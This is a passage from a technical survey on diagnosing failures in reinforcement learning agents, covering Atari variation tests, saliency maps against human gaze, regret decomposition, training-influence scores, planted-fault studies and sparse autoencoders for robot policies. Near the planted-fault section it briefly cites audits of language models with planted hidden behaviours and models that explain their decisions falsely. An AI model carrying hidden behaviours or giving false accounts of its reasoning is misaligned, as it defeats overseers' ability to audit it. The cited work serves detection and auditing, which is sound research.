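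Delfosse and Blüml answer that people cope with these changes. They recruited players online and assigned each to one game. According to the paper's appendix, 160 people completed the study, but the numbers 128 and 134 appear elsewhere in the paper. The players practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game and a variation for 15 minutes each. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell by about a tenth in Bank Heist and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a different maze that was not obviously easier.

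This answers the objection that the variations are harder. It also shows that the agents lack a robustness that people have, since a person who has learned to hit a white ball can hit a red one. But it doesn't explain why any particular agent failed, because people would cope equally well whether the agent had been following the opponent's paddle or couldn't handle an unfamiliar image.

The comparison between people and agents is also weaker for Pong than the headline result suggests. People lost heavily in both versions, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for their scores overlap (−18 to −10 and −17 to −6). They always played the variation second, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. They could also learn during those 15 minutes, while the agents could not. Against the lazy opponent, people averaged −12.2, only slightly better than C51's −13. The agents' scores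 fell sharply, but from a level that people never reached. People did not play against the invisible opponent, the version with the most unfamiliar images.

The test with the lazy opponent is the better evidence, because every object looks normal and only the combination of positions is unusual. Together with the tree that compared the two paddles, it makes reliance on the opponent the most likely explanation for the collapse in Pong. This evidence doesn't show how much the agents also relied on the ball.

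Measuring where the agent's paddle stops against a lazy opponent would help to show which explanation is right. An agent that copies the opponent should stop near the opponent's height, and one that averages the positions of the opponent and the ball should stop between them. If the agent is confused, its paddle should end up in places unrelated to either.

A researcher could also shift the opponent's paddle by 3 or 4 pixels in a single frame, leave the ball where it is, and recompute the action probabilities. The opponent's normal delay already produces gaps of about that size, so the image would be no more unusual than many in training. If the probabilities shifted in the same direction as the paddle, the image's unfamiliarity would be an unlikely explanation for the change.

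## Atari agents and human gaze: failing to see or failing to decide

An agent that runs into a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man may not have recognised the ghost, or may have recognised it and moved the wrong way. Telling these apart with a saliency map requires some standard for what a good player would use in the same frame. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses human eye movements as that standard.

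### Comparing saliency maps with eye tracking

The eye movements came from Atari-HEAD, a set of recordings of people playing Atari games almost frame by frame, with time to look before each action. Agents often die in situations that these expert players rarely reached, so Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict where a person would look in any frame. On new recordings, the network's gaze maps had an average correlation of 0.56 with real gaze.

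For the agents, they used the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues. They trained PPO agents on six games and averaged the maps of five agents per game. They then compared agent and human maps by ordinary correlation and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_i Q_i \log \frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

Here Q is the human map and P the agent's, each scaled to add up to 1. The divergence is high mainly when the agent's map gives little weight to places where people look. Suppose a person's gaze is split equally between Ms. Pac-Man and a ghost. If the agent's map gives them 0.4 each and a piece of fruit 0.2, the divergence is 0.22. If it gives Ms. Pac-Man 0.9 and the ghost and the fruit 0.05 each, the divergence is 0.86.

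The correlation between agent and human maps rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after. Within each game where the agents scored at all, similarity and score rose together (an average correlation of 0.81). This is weak evidence that human-like maps cause good play, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

### Deaths in Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge

To study failures, Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life and compared them with 100 ordinary frames. They left out Freeway, where the agents played almost perfectly. They diagnosed "bad perception" if the agent's maps were less like the human maps before a death than in ordinary frames, and "bad policy" if the maps were more alike.

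The agents' failures in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest were classified as bad policy. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, the agent's map and the human map both marked the character and the approaching ghost, but the agent ran into the ghost. Failures in Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer crosses rooms full of ladders and enemies, were classified as bad perception. In one frame, the agent's map marked the bottom of a ladder, while the human map marked the explorer and the enemy.

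The agents never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, so training gave them almost no information about which objects matter. Guo and colleagues conclude that the game is perceptually harder for the agents, but the agents' poor perception may be a result of the missing reward, and a better image network might not help. The gaze predictor was also least accurate in this game, with a correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.67 in Ms. Pac-Man, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in the predicted human gaze maps.

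The diagnosis for Ms. Pac-Man has a different weakness. Just before a death, a ghost is usually right next to the character, which leaves fewer places for either map to mark. The maps could agree more for that reason alone. Comparing deaths with narrow escapes, when a ghost is also close, would remove this difference.

The last frame may also come too late to show why the agent failed. In a Seaquest example, both maps marked the oxygen bar, which was already empty. The agent should have surfaced many steps earlier, and its map from that time would show more about the cause.

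Guo and colleagues also tested the agents on late-game frames from the human recordings, at scores the agents had never reached. Similarity fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite, where these frames contained unfamiliar objects such as a polar bear. It rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where familiar objects only became faster and more numerous. This supports the idea that new objects cause perceptual failures, though Guo and colleagues say more controlled experiments are needed. Like Atrey and colleagues, they treat saliency maps as a source of hypotheses to test. For a "bad policy" death, one could remove the ghost and check whether the action probabilities change.

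### Whether gaze is a fair standard

Eye tracking records only where people look, but people can also notice a ghost at the edge of their vision or remember an oxygen level they checked two seconds ago. An agent without memory has to get the oxygen level from the screen every time, so a bright oxygen bar on its map isn't necessarily a fault, even if people rarely look there.

Agents trained with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 had the most human-like maps. With γ at 0.9999, the Breakout agent's map mainly marked the number of lives left, which matters only in the long run. The agents trained at 0.9 also scored 15 percent more in Seaquest and 18 percent more in Ms. Pac-Man than those trained at the usual 0.99. However, γ changes both what the agent learns to pursue and what information it uses, so these gains don't show that human-like maps caused the higher scores.

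Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to identify the visual features people use to choose actions, without relying on gaze data. They trained one network to mask most of the image and another to predict the player's action from what remained. They then trained agents that received only the masked image. With an average of 16 percent of the image features left, these agents scored about as well as agents with the full image, and significantly better than agents that received only the regions where a person would be expected to look. Gaze therefore seems to leave out information that an agent needs. However, the masks may keep features that players didn't use, because a feature can help predict an action without having influenced it.

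Agreement with people doesn't guarantee good play either. In *CR-Eyes* (2026), a model of how players sample the screen in Atari games, the agent picked out its own character as relevant but still played badly.

### Recognition regret and decision regret

A definition based on reward avoids the need for a human standard. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent into an encoder ρ, which turns observations into internal features, and a decision rule π, which turns those features into actions. Let V(ρ, π) be the average return of the two together. For an agent with encoder ρ₀ and decision rule π₀, the recognition regret is

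$$R_{\text{rec}} = \max_{\rho,\pi} V(\rho,\pi) - \max_{\pi} V(\rho_0,\pi)$$

and the decision regret is

$$R_{\text{dec}} = \max_{\pi} V(\rho_0,\pi) - V(\rho_0,\pi_0)$$

Recognition regret is the return that no decision rule could recover with the agent's encoder. Decision regret is the additional return that a better rule could get from the same features. They add up to the agent's total regret. A feature that never appears in any observation adds to neither, because the best possible agent couldn't observe it either.

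These quantities are hard to measure in the game where the agent trained. Training has already searched for a good decision rule, so repeating the search would probably find a similar one and give a decision regret near zero. Hüyük and colleagues therefore measure regret in a changed game, using three agents:

1. the original agent;
2. an agent with the original encoder and a decision rule retrained in the changed game;
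3. an agent trained entirely in the changed game.

The gain from the first to the second estimates decision regret, and the gain from the second to the third estimates recognition regret.

An invented game shows how the split works. A door is on the left or the right with equal probability, and choosing the door's side earns 1 point. In training, the left door is always red and the right door is always blue. In the test, both are grey. Suppose one encoder keeps only the door's colour, and another keeps its colour and position. With either encoder, the agent learns the rule "go right if the door is blue, otherwise left".

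| What the encoder keeps | Original agent | Decision rule retrained | Everything retrained | Recognition regret | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Colour and position | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both original agents always go left in the test, so watching them play would reveal no difference. The first agent's encoder has dropped the position, and no decision rule can recover it. Hüyük and colleagues call this kind of encoder under-specific. The second agent's encoder, which they would call over-specific, has kept the position along with the spurious colour, so only the decision rule needs to change.

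### Testing the split

In a first check, forcing agents to take random actions some of the time produced mostly decision regret, while hiding random pixels from a trained agent produced mostly recognition regret. Both results held in a maze and in Pong.

They then built a version of the door problem in a small maze, where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door in one of three places. The colour of the key and door indicated the door's location in training, but was always grey in the test. They filtered the images to control what each agent could learn from. The table shows average results from five runs, scaled so that the largest possible regret is 1.

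| What the filter does | Regret in training | Recognition regret in test | Decision regret in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.002 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Hides the colours | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Hides the door's place with false doors | 0.070 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Hides both | 0.279 | 0.256 | 0.023 |
| Gives each object-and-colour pair its own code | 0.002 | 0.536 | 0.432 |

The first three rows follow the expected pattern, but the split between recognition and decision regret is noisy, with standard deviations of 0.388 and 0.365 for the unfiltered agent. The last row doesn't fit the definitions. Hüyük and colleagues describe this agent as extremely over-specific, which should mean mostly decision regret, but its recognition regret was higher.

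The third and fourth rows also suggest that an encoder can fail because of what it learned, even if it receives the same information as another. The two filters produce identical images in the grey test mazes, but the encoder trained with colours had more than twice the recognition regret. Another possible explanation is that retraining worked less well for that encoder.

The results in Pong were clearer. Hüyük and colleagues made the game deterministic and added a bar that counted frames, so that an agent could win by timing alone. They also added distracting images that changed between training and test. An agent that received only the bar had a recognition regret of 0.737 and a decision regret of 0.217 when the game started from a new position. An agent that received the game and the distracting images had almost no recognition regret but a decision regret of 0.641 when the images were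 new. Its encoder still held the information it needed to play, so retraining the decision rule was enough.

Knowing how an agent's regret splits between recognition and decision doesn't guarantee an easy repair. When the researchers gave the unfiltered maze agent a smaller encoder to stop it from keeping irrelevant details, its decision regret fell. But the encoder then kept the colour and lost the door's location, so recognition regret rose and total regret did not improve.

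The split also depends on where the researcher draws the line between encoder and decision rule, since the later layers of an encoder may already make part of the decision. The line is easier to draw in a system with separate parts. *Learning to Look* (2024) describes a system in which one policy searches for a visual cue, an encoder interprets it and a second policy acts on it. Each part can fail on its own, and on real robots the acting policy often failed because training data were scarce.

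### Reading the maze and clearing it

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, tested perception and control separately in a Pac-Man agent based on a vision-language model, which takes images and text. To test perception, they had the model transcribe 531 screenshots into maps. After training on mazes of a single size, the model got every cell right in 48.2 percent of the screenshots. Training on several sizes raised this to 75.5 percent, and further training of the language part to 80.4 percent.

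To test control, they left the model's weights unchanged and improved only the surrounding program's rules for judging whether a route is safe and for following it. With three extra lives, the agent then cleared 62 of 64 games, up from 40, and with none it cleared 27, up from 7. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from the control rules. However, the program took the ghosts' positions from the game's internal state, so the test can't show how many games the agent would lose by misreading the screen.

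A count of perfect maps also gives every wrong cell the same weight. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compared models that predict what will happen in a small game, with errors added to different features. Models whose total errors were within 1 percent of each other differed by 60 percentage points in success rate, depending on whether the errors affected features that mattered for the decision.

### Following objects through training

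None of these tests shows when in training a fault arose. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this by measuring an agent's reliance on each object at regular intervals. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output among the units that produced it, one layer at a time, while keeping the total the same. The score of an object o is the average over a set of images of

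$$h(o) = \sum_k R_k \sum_{p \in o} R_p^{(k)}$$

where R_k is the relevance of unit k in the last hidden layer, and R_p^{(k)} is the part of that unit's relevance that comes from pixel p. Suppose two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.3, and the ball accounts for 50 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second. The ball's score is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. Beylier and colleagues used the same 50 labelled images throughout training, so any change in the scores had to come from the network.

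They trained ten agents with each of four methods: PPO, A2C (another actor-critic method), DQN and its variant QR-DQN. In Breakout, all four first shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before their scores improved noticeably. Later, DQN and QR-DQN shifted back to the bricks, which reached about 60 percent of the total, compared with about 20 percent for PPO and A2C. QR-DQN, PPO and A2C all ended with game scores of around 400, so comparing scores alone would not have revealed the difference between QR-DQN and the other two.

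Beylier and colleagues tested this by changing the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while PPO and A2C played about as well as before. Recolouring the wall and score display affected none of the four. In *HackAtari*, the PPO agents' performance collapsed when the ball and paddle changed colour, which is consistent with PPO's reliance on those objects in Beylier and colleagues' study.

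A likely cause is the replay buffer, a store of past experiences that DQN and QR-DQN reuse many times. Increasing its size from 100 to 1,000,000 experiences raised the bricks' share from about 25 to 60 percent. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect on QR-DQN was weaker, so the buffer is probably not the whole explanation.

The same measurements can show when an agent relies on something irrelevant. In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, agents relied mostly on the rewarded ball but also somewhat on the other one. When they could reach only one of the two, they sometimes went for the unrewarded ball.

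A third experiment used a simulated arm that presses one of four coloured buttons. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied mainly on information about the arm's position. Agents trained with moving buttons relied significantly more on the image of the buttons (p = 0.009), though they scored far worse (−4.5 against 76.4). Beylier and colleagues suggest that the first group had overfitted, but ignoring the image is not a mistake while the buttons stay fixed. Testing those agents with moved buttons would show whether ignoring the image then makes them fail.

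The method needs a person to label the objects, and it can miss relations such as the distance between a ball and a paddle. For PPO and A2C, the layer it examines feeds both the actor and the critic, so the scores don't show which of them uses an object.

### Tracing a fault to training records

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, trace what an agent learns to individual records, each of which holds one step of play and its estimated advantage. For each record z in the batch that PPO collects before an update, they calculate an influence score:

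$$I(z) = \sum_j \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_j, z)$$

Here θ_j are the network's weights at step j of the update, L is the PPO objective for that record, and f measures how well the policy favours actions with positive advantages across the whole batch. The score is positive if learning from the record improves f and negative if it makes f worse.

The most harmful records tended to have misleading advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, one of the environments, a character must cross a small grid without falling into holes. The agent receives the number of its square, so it has no image to misread. Yet some steps away from the goal had positive advantages, and some steps towards it had negative ones.

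This can happen by luck. Suppose the critic estimates that the character has a 30 percent chance of reaching the goal. The character steps the wrong way but reaches the goal anyway, so the estimated advantage is about +0.7, leaving discounting aside. If that step leads to the goal only 20 percent of the time, its true advantage is −0.1, but the positive estimate causes PPO to make the step more probable. To check for such errors, Hu and colleagues averaged the results of many attempts that started from the same square with the same action. Many of the most harmful records had estimates with the wrong sign and a large error.

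They then removed some of the harmful records before each update. Across six environments, this reduced the number of training rounds needed to match ordinary PPO by 20 to 67 percent, while removing records at random made learning worse. Removing every record with a negative score often helped less than removing only some of them. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the average reduction was 28.2 percent when they removed an eighth of these records and 8.9 percent when they removed them all. The method also cut the total running time to about a quarter when they trained a language model to produce less toxic text.

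Wrong signs don't explain everything the score detects. Removing records based directly on a wrong sign and a large error worked almost as well in FrozenLake, but did worse than ordinary PPO in a larger grid world. The agent rarely repeated the same step in the larger world, so the estimates of the true advantage may have been too noisy.

Hu and colleagues also traced how an agent in a driving game learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records linked "slower" with a positive advantage, or other actions with a negative one, regardless of traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar situations in which a car was close ahead. A fault that appears early in training may therefore have little to do with the situation in which the agent later fails.

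The measure f relies on the same advantage estimates that may be wrong, so it works only if those estimates are right on the whole across the batch. In one round where ordinary PPO got worse, removing the flagged records sometimes failed to help. The scores also cover just one round. Each update changes how the agent acts and therefore which records it collects next, and Hu and colleagues have no way to trace influence across rounds. Their method can find a misleading record in the latest batch, but not the early records that led a finished agent to run into ghosts.

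## Planted faults: whether explanations help people and programs find them

When a trained agent runs into a ghost, nobody knows the correct diagnosis in advance, so it is hard to check whether an explanation led anyone to it. Researchers can avoid this problem by breaking an agent on purpose. Greydanus and colleagues did this with their hint pixels, and others have since planted faults in an agent's input, reward or training code. Most of these studies measure whether an explanation helps people find the fault, but a recent proposal would measure whether it helps a program repair the agent.

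### An agent without its own ship

In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at rows of descending aliens and takes cover under three barriers. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained one agent normally and another that could not see its own ship, because they masked that part of the image during both training and play.

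They settled on this fault after trying others. An agent with half the screen blocked played only in the visible half, and an agent that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game under the barriers, so people could easily spot both faults. Hiding the barriers had no effect because the agent learned where they were, and an agent that couldn't see the aliens never learned to play well. The agent that couldn't see its own ship took much longer to train than the normal one but reached almost the same average score, possibly because its shots gave away the ship's position.

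### The smallest change that would alter the action

A counterfactual image shows how little would have to change in a scene for the agent to choose a different action. If the agent moved left and fired, the image might show the same scene with one alien missing, where the agent would move right instead.

Simply adjusting pixels until the action changes doesn't work well, because a network can respond to changes that people can't notice. Olson and colleagues instead trained extra networks to draw a complete new game image. They left the agent's own network unchanged and treated it as two parts. One turns the image into 256 internal features, and the other turns those features into action probabilities. The method then works as follows:

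1. An encoder compresses the image into 16 numbers. Its training discourages it from keeping anything that would reveal the agent's action probabilities.
2. A generator learns to redraw the image from these 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities to draw whatever the encoder left out.
3. A search looks for internal features close to the current ones that would make a different action, a′, more probable.
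4. The generator redraws the image from the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

The search uses a compressed version of the agent's features, which helps it stay near combinations that occur in real play. If w₀ is the current point, the search looks for the point w that minimises

$$\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(a' \mid w)\big)$$

The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable. If a change raises the probability of a′ from 10 to 60 percent, the second term falls from −0.11 to −0.92, so the change is worth making only if the squared distance is below about 0.81.

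If an agent does not use an object, the object's position gives little information about the action, so the encoder can keep that position and the generator need not move the object. The ship stayed in place in every image that Olson and colleagues generated for the agent that could not see it.

### From 57 to 90 percent

Olson and colleagues recruited 60 people who were not experts in machine learning. The participants played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent had a malfunctioning sensor and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

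Next, participants studied ten explanations for each agent. Each explanation showed the original image, a changed image and coloured highlights of the differences. Participants ticked the objects that the agent seemed to use. They then saw a chart totalling their ticks and answered the original questions again.

Half the participants received generated images, and the others received real frames. To select each real frame, the program searched 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent had chosen a different action, then took the one with the most similar internal features.

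| Answer | Generated images: before (%) | After (%) | Real frames: before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct agent | 57 | 90 | 63 | 47 |
| Wrong agent | 33 | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| Can't tell | 10 | 3 | 7 | 23 |
| Named the exact fault | 0 | 60 | 0 | 17 |

The group with real frames went through the same steps, but its success at picking the faulty agent went from 63 to 47 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. Practice alone therefore can't explain the other group's gain. Several participants in the group with real frames said the frames confused them. Often none of the 25 million available frames closely matched the original. Some of the frames shown had many more or fewer aliens, and in one example for the faulty agent the ship had also moved, which hid the fault.

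This task was much easier than an ordinary diagnosis. Participants knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty, that the problem was in its sensors, and that it affected one of four objects. Someone investigating a real failure usually knows none of this.

### Images that rarely changed the action

A counterfactual image is supposed to make the agent choose a specific new action. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), a team that included Olson, tested this in *GANterfactual-RL* by feeding generated images back into the same two Space Invaders agents. The images produced the intended action in only 18 percent of cases for the normal agent and 17 percent for the faulty one, about as often as choosing randomly among the game's six actions. The test may have been somewhat harsh, because the agents normally receive four successive frames and here received four copies of one. But the team's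 new method reached 70 and 53 percent in the same test.

The older images were therefore mostly wrong about what would change the agent's action, yet they helped people find the fault. Huber and colleagues suggest that the older method is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged. This was enough to find the fault, because the agent probably ignores or can't detect an object that stays the same while others change. The 90 percent result doesn't show that the images would correctly explain why the agent fired at a particular moment.

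For a harder task, Huber and colleagues trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards, so that one mainly pursued blue ghosts, one pursued power pills and one avoided ghosts. Participants had to identify the object that mattered most to each agent. They averaged 0.80 out of three points without explanations, 1.18 with the older images and 1.65 with the new ones.

Neither kind of image helped participants choose the agent that would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues point out that making this choice also takes knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts.

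### Frogger players with known weaknesses

In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) planted faults in both the observation and the reward. They used a version of Frogger, a game in which frogs must cross a busy road and then a river by jumping on logs. At each step, the agent received only what was visible to the north, south, east and west.

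An "optimized" agent was tuned to notice cars at a moderate distance. A "high-vision" agent noticed cars more than twice as far away. A "fear-water" agent noticed cars at the same distance as the optimized one, but its penalty for dying in the river was 10,000 points instead of 200.

The agent played worse when it could detect cars from farther away. The high-vision agent reached level 2.0 on average, compared with 4.6 for the optimized agent, and lost about 70 percent of its lives by running out of moves. Its observation showed that a car was present but not how far away it was, so the agent could not tell a distant car from one about to hit the frog. The fear-water agent could cross the road but did not jump onto the logs, and it never got past level 1.

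Sequeira and Gervasio then showed people short videos of all three agents, calling the agents "players" so that people would take them for humans. They compared 11 ways of choosing the clips, such as picking the agent's best moments, its worst moments or the situations it met most often. After removing careless responses, they had answers from 77 people about where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, how far it could get and whether it needed help.

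No way of choosing clips gave people an accurate picture of all three agents. Clips of the worst moments made the agents look about equally bad. Clips of common situations gave people an almost perfect idea of how far the agents would get relative to each other, but a poor idea of which agents needed more help. Showing people one clip of each type left them the least confident and often gave them the wrong impression.

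Even with a planted fault, the correct answer can be unclear. The researchers judged answers about where each agent needed practice by how often it died in each part of the game. The fear-water agent never died in the river because it never jumped in, so a viewer who correctly said that it needed practice at the river would have counted as wrong.

### Explanations that left people guessing

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found even less benefit from most explanations. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour in a single situation. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

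| Explanation | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from training | 53.0 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5 |

The reward forecasts worked well only for the agent that tried to lose a life. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify its goal from the minus sign. With the SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People also couldn't tell when they had drawn the wrong conclusion from a map. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on one, they were right 24.4 percent of the time.

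SARFA explains one action, and agents with different goals may take the same action for similar reasons, so the study is not a fair test of everything SARFA can do. For example, an agent that eats dots and one that tries to survive would both turn away from a nearby ghost. The study does show that such a map is a poor guide to an agent's goal, and that asking people whether they understood the map doesn't reliably reveal whether they did. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call for measures based on what people can do with an explanation.

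### Scoring an explanation by the repair

Repairing the agent is one such measure. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes EvalXRL, a benchmark in which a language model acts as the programmer. The model receives a broken agent, the source code and an explanation method, and it can use the method repeatedly to test its ideas about the fault. It can also run experiments, change the code and retrain the agent. A separate program that the model cannot alter then measures how well the repaired agent performs.

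The August 2026 proposal is a design without results. The team planned to run a pilot next but does not appear to have published one by early December.

The repair score compares the repaired agent's performance with that of the broken agent and of an agent that never had the fault:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}\right)$$

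Suppose the broken agent earns 8 points per game and the agent without the fault earns 20. If the programmer's repair raises the broken agent's points to 17, the score is (17 − 8)/(20 − 8) = 0.75. If the repair lowers them to 5, the formula gives −0.25, which "clip" changes to 0. Rachum and colleagues also plan to report the unclipped score, so that readers can tell a harmful repair from one that has no effect.

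The planned faults affect three tasks. In one, the agent collects treasures worth 10 points or 1 point and avoids pits in a small grid. The other two are cooling a data centre and controlling traffic lights. The table lists some of the nine proposed faults.

| Task | Planted fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure grid | The discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99 | The agent settles for small treasures nearby |
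| Treasure grid | Training cuts large rewards down to the size of small ones | The agent has no reason to prefer large treasures |
| Data centre | A temperature sensor reads 5°C too high | The agent cools more than it needs to |
| Data centre | The agent trained on summer weather but runs in winter | The agent meets unfamiliar conditions |
| Traffic lights | The agent trained on light traffic but runs at rush hour | The agent handles heavy traffic badly |

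The discount fault shows how a small code change can alter behaviour. With γ at 0.3, a large treasure five steps away is worth 10 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.02, while a small treasure one step away is worth 0.3. With γ at 0.99, the large treasure is worth about 9.5 and the small one 0.99.

Two controls help interpret each score. In one, the programmer gets no explanation method and has to work from the code and its own experiments. In the other, it gets a plain description of the fault. If the repair scores are 0.50 without a method, 0.65 with one and 0.80 with the description, the method raises the score by 0.15, half as much as the description does. A programmer given the description may still score below 1, because fixing a fault can be harder than finding it.

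### When a true symptom makes the repair worse

Rachum and colleagues predict that, for at least one fault, at least one explanation method will lead to worse repairs than no method. They expect this when a method reports with high confidence a real symptom that did not cause the failure.

The faulty temperature sensor could produce such a case. An attribution method might correctly show that the temperature reading made the agent increase the cooling. The programmer might then retrain the agent to respond less to temperature, although the fault was in the sensor and the agent's response was right for the reading it received. If the sensor were later repaired, the retrained agent might cool too little.

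The prediction is easy to meet because it requires only one harmful combination of method and fault. That would show that a faithful explanation can do harm, but not how often it does. Rachum and colleagues also predict that different methods will help with different faults. If they are right, a single ranking of methods would be misleading.

Studies of language models with planted behaviour offer some indirect evidence. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an investigating program various tools to uncover hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, in 56 models. Even when a tool could produce accurate hypotheses, the program did not always use it well or benefit from it. *Pando* (2026) planted known decision rules in language models and compared questioning the models with methods that examine their internals. Questioning worked at least as well as any of these methods when a model explained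 its decisions truthfully, but gradient-based attribution helped when the explanations were false or missing.

### Whether the results carry over

Planted faults may not resemble the ones that arise on their own. Rachum and colleagues mention faulty data pipelines and mismatched software versions but leave them off their list. Researchers also choose faults that suit the experiment. Olson and colleagues rejected faults that were obvious from watching the agent, so the 57 percent success rate with videos alone partly reflects that choice. Their fault also had a single cause, whereas several of the CoinRun deaths seemed to combine a hidden object or a bad decision with an unlucky draw. In Pong, researchers weren't told that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle, and the maps looked reassuring.

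A planted fault may also be too easy to find in the code. A discount factor of 0.3 is so unusual that a language model might flag it without any explanation, particularly if its training data included similar bugs. The control without a method would then score close to 1, and an explanation could barely improve on that. Sampling faults from real projects would make the test more realistic, but Rachum and colleagues note that such faults are often hard to separate from the details of their projects.

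A method that helps a program may not help a person. A language model can read long tables of numbers and run many experiments, but it may get less from a picture or a video than a person would. Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that fails to help the program is unlikely to help people. That is doubtful for visual methods, since the people in the Space Invaders study relied on coloured highlights and a chart. Clearer instructions could also raise a method's score without any change to the method itself.

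The same problem can arise between two programs. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), which concerns failed language-model agents, recommends testing repairs on the agent that people will use, because a repair that works with a stronger model may not work with that agent. To compare programs with people, Rachum and colleagues suggest interviewing about 12 experienced programmers. The interviews would test whether the programmers can diagnose the faults rather than repair them, since a repair also depends on programming skill.

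## Robot arms: reading a failure from the network's internal features

When a robot arm closes its gripper a few centimetres short of a bowl, the policy may have misjudged where the bowl was or started closing the gripper too early. A video looks the same either way. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method meant to tell such causes apart by monitoring named features inside the network while the robot works.

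They tested MIND on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies learned largely by imitating recorded demonstrations, so this case does not diagnose a reinforcement learning agent, though researchers could apply the method to one. The closest published case with reinforcement learning seems to be a puzzle game. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent to sort objects into buckets under a hidden rule, first on worked examples and then with an actor-critic method. One feature activated when the agent began an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that was right about half the time. Tan and colleagues did not change any features to test whether the agent used them.

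### Why a single neuron is hard to interpret

One layer of OpenVLA, a policy that Ahmed and colleagues tested, produces 4,096 numbers for each token. A token is a patch of the image, a piece of the instruction or a part of the next action. The policy probably represents more than 4,096 things, and it can do so by using a different pattern across many neurons, called a direction, for each one. Each neuron then takes part in many patterns, which researchers call superposition.

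An invented layer with two neurons and three facts shows the effect:

$$u_{\text{closing}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad u_{\text{near}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad u_{\text{lifted}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If the first neuron reads −0.5, the gripper may be near the bowl or the bowl may be in the air. Telling these cases apart requires both neurons. The three directions add up to zero, so the scheme works only when few of the facts hold at once.

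### How a sparse autoencoder separates the meanings

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions from recorded activations. For an activation vector x, it computes a strength α for each feature and then rebuilds x from the features' directions:

$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise

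$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. Suppose x is exactly the "near" direction above. A strength of 1 for "near" alone reconstructs it perfectly. So does a strength of 2 for "near" and 1 for each of the others, because equal amounts of all three cancel. The penalty is λ for the first solution and 4λ for the second, so training favours using "near" alone.

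The autoencoder learns its features without labels for what they should mean. The full set of features is called a dictionary. MIND's dictionary for OpenVLA has 16,384 features, and about 50 or fewer are active for a typical token.

### Giving a feature a name

Ahmed and colleagues fixed a list of concepts before they examined any features. Some describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, the simulator supplies the correct label for every frame. A feature fires when its strength exceeds a set level, and two ratios measure how well it fits a concept:

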